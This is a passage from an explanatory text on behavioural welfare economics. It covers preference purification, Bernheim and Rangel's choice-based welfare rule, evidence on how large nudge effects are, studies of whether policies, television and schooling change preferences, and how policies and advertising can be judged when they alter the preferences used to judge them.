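Some economists go further and argue that Ana and Ben do have consistent preferences but make errors in acting on them. The planner can collect their choices, work out which errors affected those choices, and reconstruct what Ana and Ben would have chosen without the errors. Both critics and defenders call this preference purification. Harsanyi had similarly replaced people's actual preferences with informed ones. Sunstein and Thaler had in mind the choices people would make with "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of self-control".

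Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden attacked this idea in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that makes errors, so that removing the errors would reveal the agent's consistent preferences. But psychologists have found no such agent, and the three economists saw no reason to expect better reasoning to produce one.

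Suppose a man chooses cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even with all the facts about nutrition, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control, he may still feel more like having cake when he sees it first, and he may know this about himself without regarding it as a mistake. He can't work out by logic how much he should want cake. A planner who insists that his preference must be the same in both arrangements is adding a requirement of consistency and presenting the result as the man's own preference.

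Hausman replied that purification does not need an inner agent. A planner need only identify what distorted a choice, such as a false belief or a slip in arithmetic, and ask what the person would have preferred without it. This reply works for ordinary mistakes. Ben's underestimate of his chances of a quick ride is a mistake even if he has no inner agent with a complete ranking of all possible journeys. The reply does not help with the tick-box, because the patients made no identifiable mistake. They had read the same options as everyone else, and they kept their choices after learning how the form might have influenced them.

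We also can't safely assume that people will arrive at the right preference if they think harder. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, researchers encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate and had others answer by intuition. The two groups' choices about life support did not differ. The patients' intuitions may already have expressed their values, or the patients may have had no settled preference for deliberation to uncover. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, but deliberation did not correct the patients' choices under either one.

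Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, raised a separate difficulty. Even perfectly consistent choices may fail to reveal what makes a person better off. He considered people who feel guilty when they pass up a more virtuous option. In simplified form, a person's well-being is

pleasure of what he takes − α × (virtue of the best option available − virtue of what he takes),

where α measures the strength of his guilt. Suppose a salad has a virtue of 2 and gives him 1 unit of pleasure, cake has a virtue of 1 and gives him 5, and α is 10. With both on the counter, the salad gives him 1 and cake gives him 5 − 10 × (2 − 1) = −5, so he always takes the salad. If the cafeteria stops serving salad, he eats cake without guilt and his well-being is 5. Removing the option that he always chooses has made him better off.

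Someone who hated cake, with a pleasure of −5, would make the same choices, and removing the salad would harm him. The manager can't tell the two men apart by their choices, even by asking each in advance whether he would like the salad removed. The first man could still have salad at that point, so he would feel guilty about giving it up and would ask to keep it. Bernheim also noted that a person can choose with perfect consistency by working through a checklist, without having any objective that a planner could recover.

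### Counting only what people never choose against

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel therefore gave up looking for hidden preferences. Their rule, which they published in 2009, is that x is better for a person than y if the person never chooses y when both are available. To state it exactly, they describe each choice by the set of options X and the conditions d, which include the default, the order of the options and any anchor. Then

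x P* y exactly when the person does not choose y in any situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

If a person's choices do not depend on d and are otherwise consistent, P* is just their ordinary ranking. Bernheim gives several possible reasons for deferring to choice in this way. Choices may be good evidence of well-being, a government that defers to them may govern better, or choices may deserve respect in themselves. A planner can use the rule without deciding between them.

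The rule also never ranks options in a circle. Suppose Ana's choices made A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. If someone offered her all three, she could not choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. But she has to choose one, so the circle is impossible. There is therefore always an option that no other beats, even for someone whose choices look erratic.

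The rule's drawback is that it often ranks neither option above the other. Here is what three imaginary patients would choose on each form.

| | Comfort care ticked | Nothing ticked | Life extension ticked | Better for the patient under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Comfort | Comfort | Comfort | Comfort care |
| David | Life extension | Life extension | Life extension | Life extension |
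| Elena | Comfort | Comfort | Life extension | Neither |

Elena chooses comfort care on two forms out of three, but a single choice of life extension when comfort care was available is enough to stop the rule from ranking comfort care higher. Each patient in the real trial received only one form, so a doctor can't tell which of them resemble Elena, though the trial suggests that about a third do.

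Prices raise the same problem. Suppose Ana says the cycle lane is worth 30 euros a month to her if the survey first mentions a high figure, and 10 euros if it first mentions a low one. Under the rule, she is better off with the lane if it costs her less than 10 euros and worse off if it costs her more than 30, but the rule gives no ranking between those figures. If Ben still needs 20 euros in compensation, the council's sum could be anywhere from −10 to +10, so the council can't tell whether the lane passes.

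Bernheim and Rangel allow the planner to narrow the gap by discarding choices that rest on a misperception. In their example, an American visitor to London looks left, steps into the road and fails to see a lorry coming from the right, and nobody should infer that the visitor wanted to be hit. But the planner then has to decide what counts as a misperception, which is the same judgment that purification requires. The planner can easily make that judgment about the visitor but cannot make it about Elena, because she misperceives nothing on any of the forms.

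A rule that leaves some options unranked is frustrating for officials, and it leaves more unranked each time researchers find another framing that affects people's choices. But in Elena's case, leaving the two kinds of care unranked is accurate. The hospital can still choose a default for other reasons, such as the cost of care or how hard it is to reverse a mistake, but it shouldn't claim to be correcting her.

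### What a planner would have to know

Even where a mistake is real, correcting it takes a lot of information, as Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argued in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) and later in a book, *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). A planner has to know what the person would choose without the bias, how strong the bias is, how it interacts with other biases, what the person already does to resist it, how the policy will affect those efforts, and how people differ in these respects.

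Suppose that Ana would save 8 per cent of her pay if she were patient and well informed. Impatience on its own would reduce this to 5 per cent, but she knows she is impatient and has set up a standing order that raises her saving to 7 per cent. An official who has read that impatience typically lowers saving by 3 points then adds 3 points to hers. She now saves 10 per cent, which is further from her target than before. If she then cancels the standing order because the government seems to be handling her saving, she falls back to 8 per cent, and the official has reached her target only by luck.

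Rizzo and Whitman's argument is strongest against taxes and bans, which people can't easily escape if the planner has miscalculated. It is weaker against defaults, because an employer that sets the default saving rate at zero needs as much knowledge to be sure that rate is right as one that sets it higher. The argument supports making it easy to opt out, so that people who know their own circumstances can undo the planner's errors. But that protection is unreliable for the people defaults affect most, because they tend not to opt out.

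### How much do nudges change?

The hopes for nudges and the fears about them both depend on how strongly nudges affect behavior. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, in *RCTs to Scale* (2022), compared nudge experiments published in academic journals with all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such methods for governments. The units' 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people doing what the planner wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal experiments and by 1.4 points in the units' trials.

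DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 per cent of this gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and a small experiment produces one only if it happens to find a large effect. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges. Government units mostly tested letters, emails and similar messages, which one would expect to be weaker than defaults.

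In 2022, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues that combined more than 200 studies of nudges and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in the same journal that year with *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. When they corrected the data for that bias, the estimate fell to 0.04, with a range of uncertainty that reached down to zero.

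That title is stronger than an average can justify. The studies ranged from menu labels to pension defaults, and an average near zero is compatible with some nudges working well and many not working at all. The nudge units' trials are better evidence, because DellaVigna and Linos had all of them, including the failures. In those trials, the effect appears real but small. A government that sends a million reminders can reasonably hope for several thousand more people to renew a vaccination or claim a benefit, but it should not expect a reminder to have as large an effect as a tax or a subsidy.

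Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions was long the most impressive example. Employers enrol new staff unless they opt out, and early research found that far more staff joined as a result. *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), by James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues, studied the longer-term effect using records from nine American company plans. Employees often change jobs, and many withdraw their pension savings when they leave. After allowing for this, the paper estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6 per cent of income in the long run. Raising contributions automatically each year added only another 0.3 per cent, partly because many employees opted out of the increases.

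John Beshears and colleagues (2024) studied the introduction of automatic pension enrolment among small British employers and found that it increased borrowing as well as saving. Each additional month of enrolment added between £32 and £38 to the average employee's pension savings and £7 to unsecured debts such as overdrafts and personal loans. Employees also defaulted on loans slightly less often. Whether the policy corrected a mistake depends on what each employee had wanted. It did for those who had meant to join the pension but never got round to the paperwork, but it may have overridden a sensible decision by those who stayed out because they were short of cash, and pushed them into overdraft.

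## Can policies and institutions change what people want?

The claim that policy does not alter preferences, which Stigler and Becker defended, covers slow influences such as schools, television and governments as well as one-off ones such as a pre-ticked box on a form. Economists call preferences endogenous if they depend on the policies, prices, institutions or past consumption being evaluated. Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, point to a growing body of evidence that preferences are endogenous. Much of that evidence shows that policies changed people's behaviour or survey answers, which is easier to show than a change in their preferences.

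### Telling a new taste from a new belief

Suppose the council has built its cycle lane, published journey times, raised parking prices and paid for a cycling club. A year later, Ben tells a surveyor that he cycles to work and loves it. He may have come to enjoy cycling, but four other explanations are possible, and the council could test each one.

| Possible explanation | Test | What Ben does if the explanation is right |
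|---|---|---|
| Parking costs too much | Suspend the charge | Drives again |
| He now thinks the ride is usually quick | Warn him that tomorrow's ride will be slow | Drives tomorrow |
| He fears his colleagues' disapproval | Give him a parking space that nobody can see | Drives and parks there |
| He is telling the surveyor what she wants to hear | Count how often he uses his bicycle locker | Turns out to cycle rarely |
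| He enjoys slow rides more than he did | Run all four tests | Cycles throughout |

Warning Ben that the ride will be slow tests whether his preferences have changed, because his beliefs about journey times then no longer affect his choice. If only those beliefs have changed, he still prefers driving to a slow ride and will take the car. If the club has made him prefer a slow ride to a drive, he will cycle despite the warning.

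Random assignment can show that a policy changed people's behaviour, but not whether it changed their preferences. Suppose the council drew lots for places in the cycling club, and the winners later cycled more than the losers. The council would know that the club had caused the difference, but not whether members had come to like cycling or had learned a quicker route from each other.

Since 1998, the Indian state of West Bengal has reserved a third of the posts of chief village councillor for women, choosing the councils by a rule that amounts to a lottery. *Powerful Women* (Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2009) compared villages that had had a reserved post with villages that had not. In the 2008 election, women won 18.5 per cent of the unreserved chief posts in councils that had reserved the post for the previous ten years, and 11 per cent in councils that had never reserved it.

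To find out why, the researchers played villagers a recorded political speech and described imaginary leaders to them. Half the villagers heard about a man and half about a woman, with everything else identical. The participants were 6,642 men and 6,568 women, according to the Gender Action Portal's *Powerful Women*. In villages that had never had a reserved post, men rated the leader as less effective when she was a woman. This gap disappeared in villages with a past or present reserved post.

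The researchers also measured how much villagers liked male and female leaders, by asking them directly and by using a computer test to time how quickly they paired each with good or bad words. Both men and women said they liked female leaders less. The quotas did not change this stated dislike overall, though they may have deepened it among men. The computer test showed that people preferred leaders of their own sex, and the quotas didn't change that either.

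This experiment mainly shows a change in belief, although economists sometimes cite it as evidence that preferences are endogenous. Men who had seen women run a council thought better of women's competence but still disliked the idea of being led by a woman. The change in belief was enough to affect elections, although part of women's gain probably came from more women standing. If the researchers had looked only at election results, they could easily have concluded that voters' tastes had changed. However, a pairing test is an imperfect measure of taste, and ten years may be too short for tastes to change.

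### Political systems and television

The division of Germany let economists study a much longer influence. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist regime that intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed income on a large scale. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005) asked whether this had left East Germans with different preferences from West Germans. They used a large household survey in which respondents said, in 1997 and 2002, who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people in need of care. Answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces".

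In 1997, East Germans were between 15 and 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to answer "only" or "mostly the state". The gap was widest among older people, who had spent longest under separate governments. It narrowed between 1997 and 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln calculated that it would close within one or two generations.

That forecast now looks optimistic. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, convergence had almost stopped. East Germans were still 9.8 points more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for the sick, a gap only 1.5 points smaller than in 2002. At that pace the gap would take another 98 years to close. Most of the narrowing since 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones in the sample. The 2,327 people who answered in all three years showed no statistically significant convergence after 2002.

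Parents also seem to pass these attitudes on. The 2017 survey included nearly 900 people born in the 1990s, who had never lived in a divided Germany. Those with a parent from the East were more inclined to favour the state on all five questions, although only two of the differences were statistically significant. Being born in the East made no measurable difference after accounting for the parents' background.

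The German evidence shows a lasting difference in attitudes, but the cause is less certain. Some economists have objected that eastern and western Germany already differed before the war, and that many people who disliked communism left the East before 1961. The wider gap among older people only partly answers this objection, because older people would also retain more of any pre-war difference. Better evidence is that some of the gap closed among the same individuals between 1997 and 2002, when they all lived under one system.

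Events after 1990 may also have contributed. The first survey responses date from seven years after reunification, when many East Germans had lived through sudden privatisation and high unemployment. Allowing for regional unemployment reduces the estimated East German effect by roughly a quarter to a third, but unemployment rates capture only some of what people went through in those years.

The survey also can't separate tastes from beliefs. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* gives two possible causes, indoctrination in schools and getting used to a large public sector. But an East German might want as much security as a West German and trust private insurers less to provide it. Testing this would require asking people how reliable they think private insurers are, then comparing East and West Germans who gave the same answer.

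Television influences people more gently than governments do, and researchers can track when it reached each place. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) studied the Brazilian network Globo, whose evening soap operas reached most of the country. Fertility in Brazil fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, without any government programme to reduce it. Families in the soap operas were far smaller than real ones. Of the leading female characters aged fifty or under in 115 series, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one.

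Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970 and 3,147 in 1991. Political favours largely determined who got broadcasting licences, so the order in which areas received the signal had little to do with trends in their birth rates. La Ferrara and colleagues used census records to work out whether each woman in a large sample had given birth in each year from 1979 to 1991. They estimated that the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or 6 per cent of the average, which was about the same as the effect of two more years of schooling.

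The timing supports the claim that Globo caused the fall. In a later version of the paper, La Ferrara and colleagues found no decline in the years before the signal arrived, an immediate decline afterwards, and a similar effect throughout the following ten years. The effect was largest among women over 25 and in poorer households. Viewers evidently paid attention to the programmes. In 33 per cent of areas with the signal, the twenty most popular names for newborns included that of a leading character in that year's soap operas, compared with 8.5 per cent of areas without the signal. A rival network that relied on imported shows had no detectable effect on births.

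The effect was small next to Brazil's overall decline in fertility. By one estimate, receiving the signal reduced the average number of children a woman had borne by about 0.03. The average across areas fell by about 0.6 between 1970 and 1991, so television would account for roughly a twentieth of the fall. Estimates based on how many years an area had received the signal imply a larger share.

La Ferrara and colleagues describe television as shaping preferences towards fewer births, but their census data did not record what women thought or wanted. Some of their evidence suggests that women's beliefs changed. In an earlier focus group, women used photographs and drawings to portray a typical television family as small, rich and happy, and an ordinary family as larger, poor and unhappy. Births also fell more in the years after a soap opera whose heroine rose in society. A woman who had always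 wanted her children to be prosperous might have concluded from these stories that she should have fewer children. Or she might have wanted a small family all along and felt freer to have one once her neighbours were watching the same programmes.

Researchers could have learned more by asking women three questions before and after the signal arrived: how many children they would want if money were no object, how much they thought a large family cost, and how many children they thought their neighbours approved of. If only the first answer had changed, that would have been good evidence that their preferences had changed.

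### Fines, payments and moral motives

Standard theory predicts that fining people for something will make them do less of it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in Israeli day-care centres, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents arrived late. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*, the study covered ten private centres in Haifa. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks, after which six centres charged a fine for twelve weeks and the other four did not.

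Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* reports that significantly more parents came late after six day-care centres introduced a fine for lateness. Lateness roughly doubled, and it did not fall after the centres withdrew the fine. The experiment ended about four weeks after the withdrawal, so it can't show whether parents kept coming late for months or years.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that an incentive weakens a moral or other internal motive for doing the same thing. When an incentive strengthens the motive, they call it crowding in.

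But parents need not have become less considerate. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that a penalty can change people's information. Before the fine, a parent did not know how the centre would react to repeated lateness. She learned from the small fine that nothing worse was likely to happen, and she still knew this after the centre withdrew the fine. On this account, lateness stayed high because parents had new information, and their preferences had not changed.

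The way officials introduce a fine also seems to matter. A French city that fined late parents at its municipal day-care centres found after a year that lateness had fallen. The city had involved parents in planning the fine and justified it by pointing to the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the city did all this at once, we can't tell which measure reduced lateness. The threat of exclusion alone might have been enough, and it would have worked even on entirely selfish parents.

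In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed fifty experiments on incentives and moral motives. They found that crowding out was common and that crowding in also occurred, but less often. They identified four ways an incentive can affect motives: it can reveal something about the person who set it, suggest what behaviour suits the situation, make people feel controlled, or "affect the process by which people learn new preferences" (quoted by Mattauch and colleagues).

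Only that last effect would be a lasting change of preferences. If a fine makes a parent think like a customer while she is at the day-care centre, she may still think like a neighbour at home, with her general concern for other people unchanged. Most experiments in this field are too short to detect learning. To find it, researchers would have to withdraw the incentive, wait, and observe the same people in a setting where the incentive had never applied.

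Crowding out can still matter a great deal for policy. Mattauch and colleagues cite an estimate that a carbon price of £19 a tonne on food weakened shoppers' own motives so much that the price might have to rise by a further £48 to compensate. They also cite a study in which people became much less willing to accept a proposed nuclear waste site when the researchers offered them money. The offer may have made a civic duty look like a commercial deal or suggested that the site was dangerous. An example of crowding in is a scheme that rewarded buyers of low-emission cars and charged buyers of high-emission ones. Buyers moved towards cleaner cars more than the price changes could explain.

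Mattauch and colleagues treat preferences, values and habits as equivalent in their model because all three can shift demand in the same way. This makes sense for calculating how high a carbon tax must be to meet a target, but it does not help in judging whether people are better off by their own ranking, because a habit can change while the ranking stays the same.

### Programmes that set out to form preferences

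The influences described so far changed people mostly as a side effect. Researchers have also tested programmes that aim to make children more generous, more patient or more supportive of gender equality. The researchers choose at random which children or schools take part, then measure the intended change directly.

In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Fabian Kosse and colleagues (2020) studied German primary-school children from poorer families, some of whom were offered a volunteer mentor who spent time with them regularly for about a year. The researchers measured prosociality (a willingness to help, share with and trust other people) by combining the children's choices in sharing games, their answers to questions about trust, and their mothers' reports of how they behaved. Prosociality rose among the children offered a mentor, and the increase was still present two years after the mentoring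 ended. It was large enough to close the gap between poorer and richer children.

The sharing games are the best evidence here of a change in preferences, because a child who gave something away had less for herself. The trust questions instead measure what children believe about other people. A child who has spent a year with a reliable adult has good reason to think that people are reliable, even if she doesn't care about them more than before.

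Sule Alan and Seda Ertac tested lessons in patience at primary schools in Istanbul (*Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, 2018). Teachers encouraged pupils to imagine their future selves and think about how today's decisions would affect them. The researchers then let pupils choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and gave them what they chose. Pupils who had taken the lessons made more patient choices, and the difference lasted for almost three years. The result held in a second sample and with different ways of measuring patience. Pupils who had taken the lessons were also less likely to get a low mark for behaviour.

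This is strong evidence that the lessons changed behaviour, and the real rewards make it unlikely that pupils were only saying what their teachers wanted to hear. But a pupil who learns to picture next week vividly may simply have become better at predicting how much she will enjoy a reward then. Harsanyi would have called this a better-informed preference, and Stigler and Becker could have called it a skill. Such choices also depend on whether pupils trust the researchers to come back with the larger reward.

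*Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (Diva Dhar, Tarun Jain and Seema Jayachandran, 2022) evaluates a school programme in the Indian state of Haryana. The trial covered 314 government schools and about 14,000 pupils. In the schools chosen for the programme, boys and girls discussed equality between the sexes in class over more than two years. The programme made their attitudes more supportive of equality by 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers describe as converting 16 per cent of regressive attitudes. Pupils also reported behaving more equally, for example by sharing household chores. The effects were still present two years after the classes ended.

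Most of these results rest on what pupils said about themselves, and pupils may merely have learned the approved answers. Before the programme began, the researchers had used a standard questionnaire to identify pupils who tended to give answers that made them look good. The programme's effect was not concentrated among those pupils, so a wish to look good is unlikely to explain all of it. It is still hard to say what changed. A boy who stops agreeing that men should make the decisions at home may have changed his moral opinion, his beliefs about what women can do, or his idea of what his classmates think, without changing what he wants for his own marriage.

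### How stable are preferences, and how lasting are the changes?

If preferences changed easily, people's answers to the same questions would drift over time. Economists have checked this by repeatedly measuring people's patience and willingness to take risks. Over two years, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger gave around 1,400 people in the United States choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones (*Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, 2015). The overall pattern of choices stayed the same. Individuals' choices were also fairly consistent from year to year, and any changes were unrelated to changes in income and other circumstances.

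Other results look less stable. Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter (2015) followed villagers in Paraguay and found little connection between their choices in experimental games played years apart, although their answers to some survey questions were steadier. This does not necessarily mean that the villagers' preferences had changed. People misread questions, get bored and guess. If random error affects both measurements equally, then

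correlation we observe = correlation of true preferences × reliability of the measure,

where reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. If the reliability is 0.4, perfectly stable preferences will produce a correlation of only 0.4. A low correlation can therefore come from a poor test as well as from changing preferences. The same error is less of a problem in a large randomised trial, because it tends to average out when researchers compare whole groups.

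The studies of changing preferences also contain evidence of stability. Villagers in West Bengal had years of experience with women leaders under the quotas but did not come to like them more. Among East and West Germans who answered all three surveys, attitudes did not measurably converge after 2002, despite fifteen more years under the same laws and government. Any effect communism had on East Germans' attitudes has been slow to fade since reunification.

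Most of the lasting changes that researchers have measured are modest. The widest gap between East and West Germans' answers in 1997, after up to 45 years apart, was 18 percentage points. If communism moved people in only one direction, fewer than one East German in five answered differently because of it. The classes in Haryana left about five in six regressive attitudes unchanged. In Brazil, the soap operas prevented about six births a year for every thousand women of childbearing age. Effects of this size can matter across a whole population, but they fall far short of letting a planner choose what people want.

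Evidence on how long the changes last varies much more. The day-care study followed parents for only a few weeks after the fine ended, and the school and mentoring trials followed children for two or three years. La Ferrara and colleagues traced the effect of Globo for ten years, but the broadcasts continued throughout, so their results don't show whether the effect would have lasted without them. Only the German surveys cover decades after the original influence ended, and other causes are hardest to rule out in those surveys.

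Stigler and Becker's claim therefore holds up best for adults and for policies that last a few months. It is much less convincing for children, whose generosity and patience changed in randomised trials with real rewards, and for political systems that last most of a lifetime. Changes in belief could explain part of the result in several of these cases, and they explain most of it in West Bengal. A council planning a cycle lane can reasonably start from residents' current tastes and check later whether they have changed. A ministry planning ten years of schooling can't assume that pupils' preferences will stay the same whatever it teaches them.

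## How can a policy be judged when it changes the preferences used to judge it?

A council that builds a cycle lane, or a ministry that plans ten years of schooling, may change the preferences it meant to use to judge the result. If a person would rank two situations differently depending on which one she lives in, then which is better for her can depend on which ranking is used. A planner who takes preferences as given must still decide whether to use the ones people would have with the policy or without it.

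### One resident with two rankings

Suppose Ben's street can have either parking spaces or a cycle lane, and his preferences would settle after a few years with either. The council can judge a change by his current preferences or by those he would have after it.

| Used to parking, Ben prefers | Used to the lane, Ben prefers | If the council goes by his present preferences | If it goes by the preferences he would have after a change |
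|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Parking | It ends up with parking | It ends up with parking |
| Lane | Lane | It ends up with the lane | It ends up with the lane |
| Parking | Lane | It never changes the street | It keeps changing the street |
| Lane | Parking | It keeps changing the street | It never changes the street |

If Ben prefers the same street whichever one he is used to, the council gets the same answer either way. If he prefers whichever street he has, a council that starts with parking has good reason to keep it, and a council in an identical town that starts with a lane has equally good reason to keep the lane. Preferences that shift towards whatever a person has are status-quo-favouring. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, calls them "adaptive", though philosophers use that word for the lowered wants of people with few options. He notes that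 advising everyone to stay where they are would not suit economists, who have always hoped to improve things. But a council that relied on Ben's later approval could justify building the lane and then removing it.

If Ben always prefers the version of his street that he doesn't have, a council that follows his current wishes will rebuild it forever. Each change is an improvement by the preferences he has at the time, yet every second change brings back the original street. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "anti-adaptive" and suggests that people who have them value change in itself. The cycle may then be harmless, since someone who longs for the sea every winter and the mountains every summer has a stable preference for alternating between them. But it is a problem if Ben would rather keep either version permanently than live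 with the roadworks.

Preferences that favour the status quo can still lead a person in a circle when there are three options. In an example adapted from von Weizsäcker, a bus passenger prefers the car to the bus and the bus to the bicycle. After a year of driving, she prefers the bicycle to the car and the car to the bus. After a year of cycling, she prefers the bus to the bicycle and the bicycle to the car. She wants each move before she makes it and is glad of it afterwards, but after three moves she is back on the bus. Her approval before and after each move therefore doesn't prove she has made progress. Von Weizsäcker's solution needs further assumptions to rule out such circles.

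We can't determine from Ben's choices whether he is more satisfied under his old preferences or his new ones. When the cycling club raised his value for a slow ride from 2 to 7, the value of his best option rose from 6 to 7.75, which looks like a gain. But these numbers only represent how he ranks options and gambles. If we halve all the new ones, to 5 for a quick ride, 3.5 for a slow ride and 3 for driving, they describe exactly the same choices. His best option is then worth 3.875, which looks like a loss, and his choices give us no basis for preferring one scale to the other.

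Samuel Bowles (1998, quoted in Mattauch and Hepburn 2016) argued that we can't coherently evaluate new policies without considering their effects on preferences. This is true in general, but sometimes those effects don't change the verdict. The cycle lane, for example, passes the cost-benefit test both by Ben's original preferences and by those he would have if he took to cycling. The council has to choose between the two sets of preferences only if they lead to different decisions.

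### A pollution target that moves

The economist Timothy Brennan described a case in which a policy changes the preferences used to judge it, in an article for Resources for the Future, an American environmental research institute. People emit 100 tons of a pollutant, and a cost-benefit analysis finds that the best level is 60 tons. The government could tax the pollutant, but it decides to make people want greener products instead.

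A simple model reproduces Brennan's figures. Suppose that when emissions are E tons, avoiding one more ton costs 100 − E euros, and that residents together would pay v euros for each ton avoided. Further cuts are worth making until the next one costs v, so

optimal emissions = 100 − v.

At first v is 40, which makes the optimum 60 tons. People emit 100 tons, because anyone who cuts pollution bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everybody else. The government's first campaign cuts emissions to 60 tons by persuading people to buy electric cars, but it also raises v to 60, which moves the optimum to 40. A second campaign cuts emissions to 40 tons and moves the optimum to 25.

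| Residents' preferences | Value of avoiding a ton (v) | Actual emissions | Optimal emissions by these preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| After one green campaign | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| After two green campaigns | 75 | 40 | 25 |
| After a campaign to care less | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Cutting emissions further, from 60 tons to 25, would cost 2,012.50 euros. The cut is worth 35 × 40 = 1,400 euros by the residents' original preferences, so they would lose 612.50 euros. It is worth 35 × 75 = 2,625 euros by their preferences after two campaigns, so they would gain 612.50 euros. If further campaigns took emissions below 20 tons, the residents would be worse off by their original preferences than if the government had done nothing.

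Brennan considers a way to keep the optimum from shifting. If the government could make residents want emissions of no more than 60 tons and not care about further cuts, the optimum would stay at 60. But a government with that much control could make any target optimal. The cheapest option would be to teach people not to mind pollution, as in the last row of the table, and declare 100 tons ideal. A government that chooses v also chooses the optimum, so it can't use the optimum to decide what v should be.

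The government therefore needs a standard that its own campaigns don't change. Brennan suspects that this means knowing the right answer independently of what people prefer, and he proposes leaving the decision to a fair democratic process. A less demanding standard may sometimes be enough. If the residents still want to breathe easily, the government can count asthma attacks and value them by what residents would pay to avoid them. It can also consider people the campaign doesn't reach, such as those who live downwind or have not yet been born.

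Brennan admits that such control over preferences is a huge assumption, and the evidence from schools and television suggests much smaller effects. But a small change in preferences can still reverse a close decision.

### Judging advertising by old and new tastes

If a policy fails by both the old and the new preferences, a planner can reject it without choosing between them. In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) found that markets produce too much advertising that changes consumers' tastes, whether it is judged by the tastes people had before seeing it or by those they have afterward, and even if the advertiser's monopoly profits are counted as a benefit to society.

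Suppose a firm is the only seller of a scarf that costs 20 euros to make. Without advertising, its most profitable plan is to sell 100 scarves at 40 euros each. It then spends 300 euros on a campaign that makes people like the scarf more, and it sells 110 at 42 euros each. Its profit rises from 2,000 to 2,120 euros. These figures assume that the most anyone will pay for the xth scarf is 60 − 0.2x euros before the campaign and 64 − 0.2x euros after it.

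| Tastes used to value the scarves | Change for buyers | Change for the firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes throughout | −230 | +120 | −110 |
| New tastes throughout | −190 | +120 | −70 |
| Old tastes before the campaign, new tastes after it | +210 | +120 | +330 |

The last row shows an easy mistake, which is to count the buyers' increased desire for scarves as a benefit to them, although the two sets of tastes have no common scale. If we use either set throughout, the campaign costs more than it is worth. The ten extra scarves cost 200 euros to make and 300 euros to promote, but buyers value them at only 390 euros by their old tastes and 430 by their new ones. The firm profits because its customers also pay 2 euros more for each of the 100 scarves it would have sold anyway, a total of 200 euros.

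For a small increase in advertising, the general rule is

change in total benefit = change in profit − (number sold × rise in price).

The firm advertises until a little more would no longer add to its profit. If that last bit of advertising raises the price, it makes society worse off. A profitable campaign can still benefit society, but only if the extra profit exceeds the extra revenue from existing sales. Dixit and Norman found that the case against advertising was even stronger when several firms compete. The argument covers advertising that changes tastes rather than informs, and it doesn't apply when advertising lowers prices.

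Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that the result does not carry over to markets with more than one consumer. Dixit and Norman had assumed that, before the advertising, the goods already belonged to the people who would value them most after it. Suppose the campaign raises Ana's value for a scarf from 30 euros to 80, while Ben's stays at 41. Ben buys the scarf at the old price of 40 euros, but at 42 Ana buys it instead. By the new tastes, this change of buyer is a gain of 39 euros, and two such cases would outweigh the 70-euro loss in the table. By the old tastes, each case adds a loss of 11 euros. With many consumers, then, the planner may again have to choose between old and new tastes.

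Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy offered a way to avoid that choice in a 1993 article, which *The Economics of Advertising* reprints alongside this exchange. They treated an advertisement as a good or a bad in itself, which affects how much people enjoy the product but leaves their tastes fixed. This extends Becker's earlier work with Stigler and has the same weakness, because an observer who sees only that more scarves were sold can't tell whether the advertisement changed people's tastes or acted as a second good that made scarves more enjoyable.

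### Which preferences measure the gains from trade?

Cowen (1993) points out in *The Scope and Limits of Preference Sovereignty* that economists measure all gains from trade against fixed preferences, both when they argue that voluntary trades make people better off and when they weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Changing preferences therefore complicate these judgments as well as judgments about advertising, where the firm sets out to change what people want.

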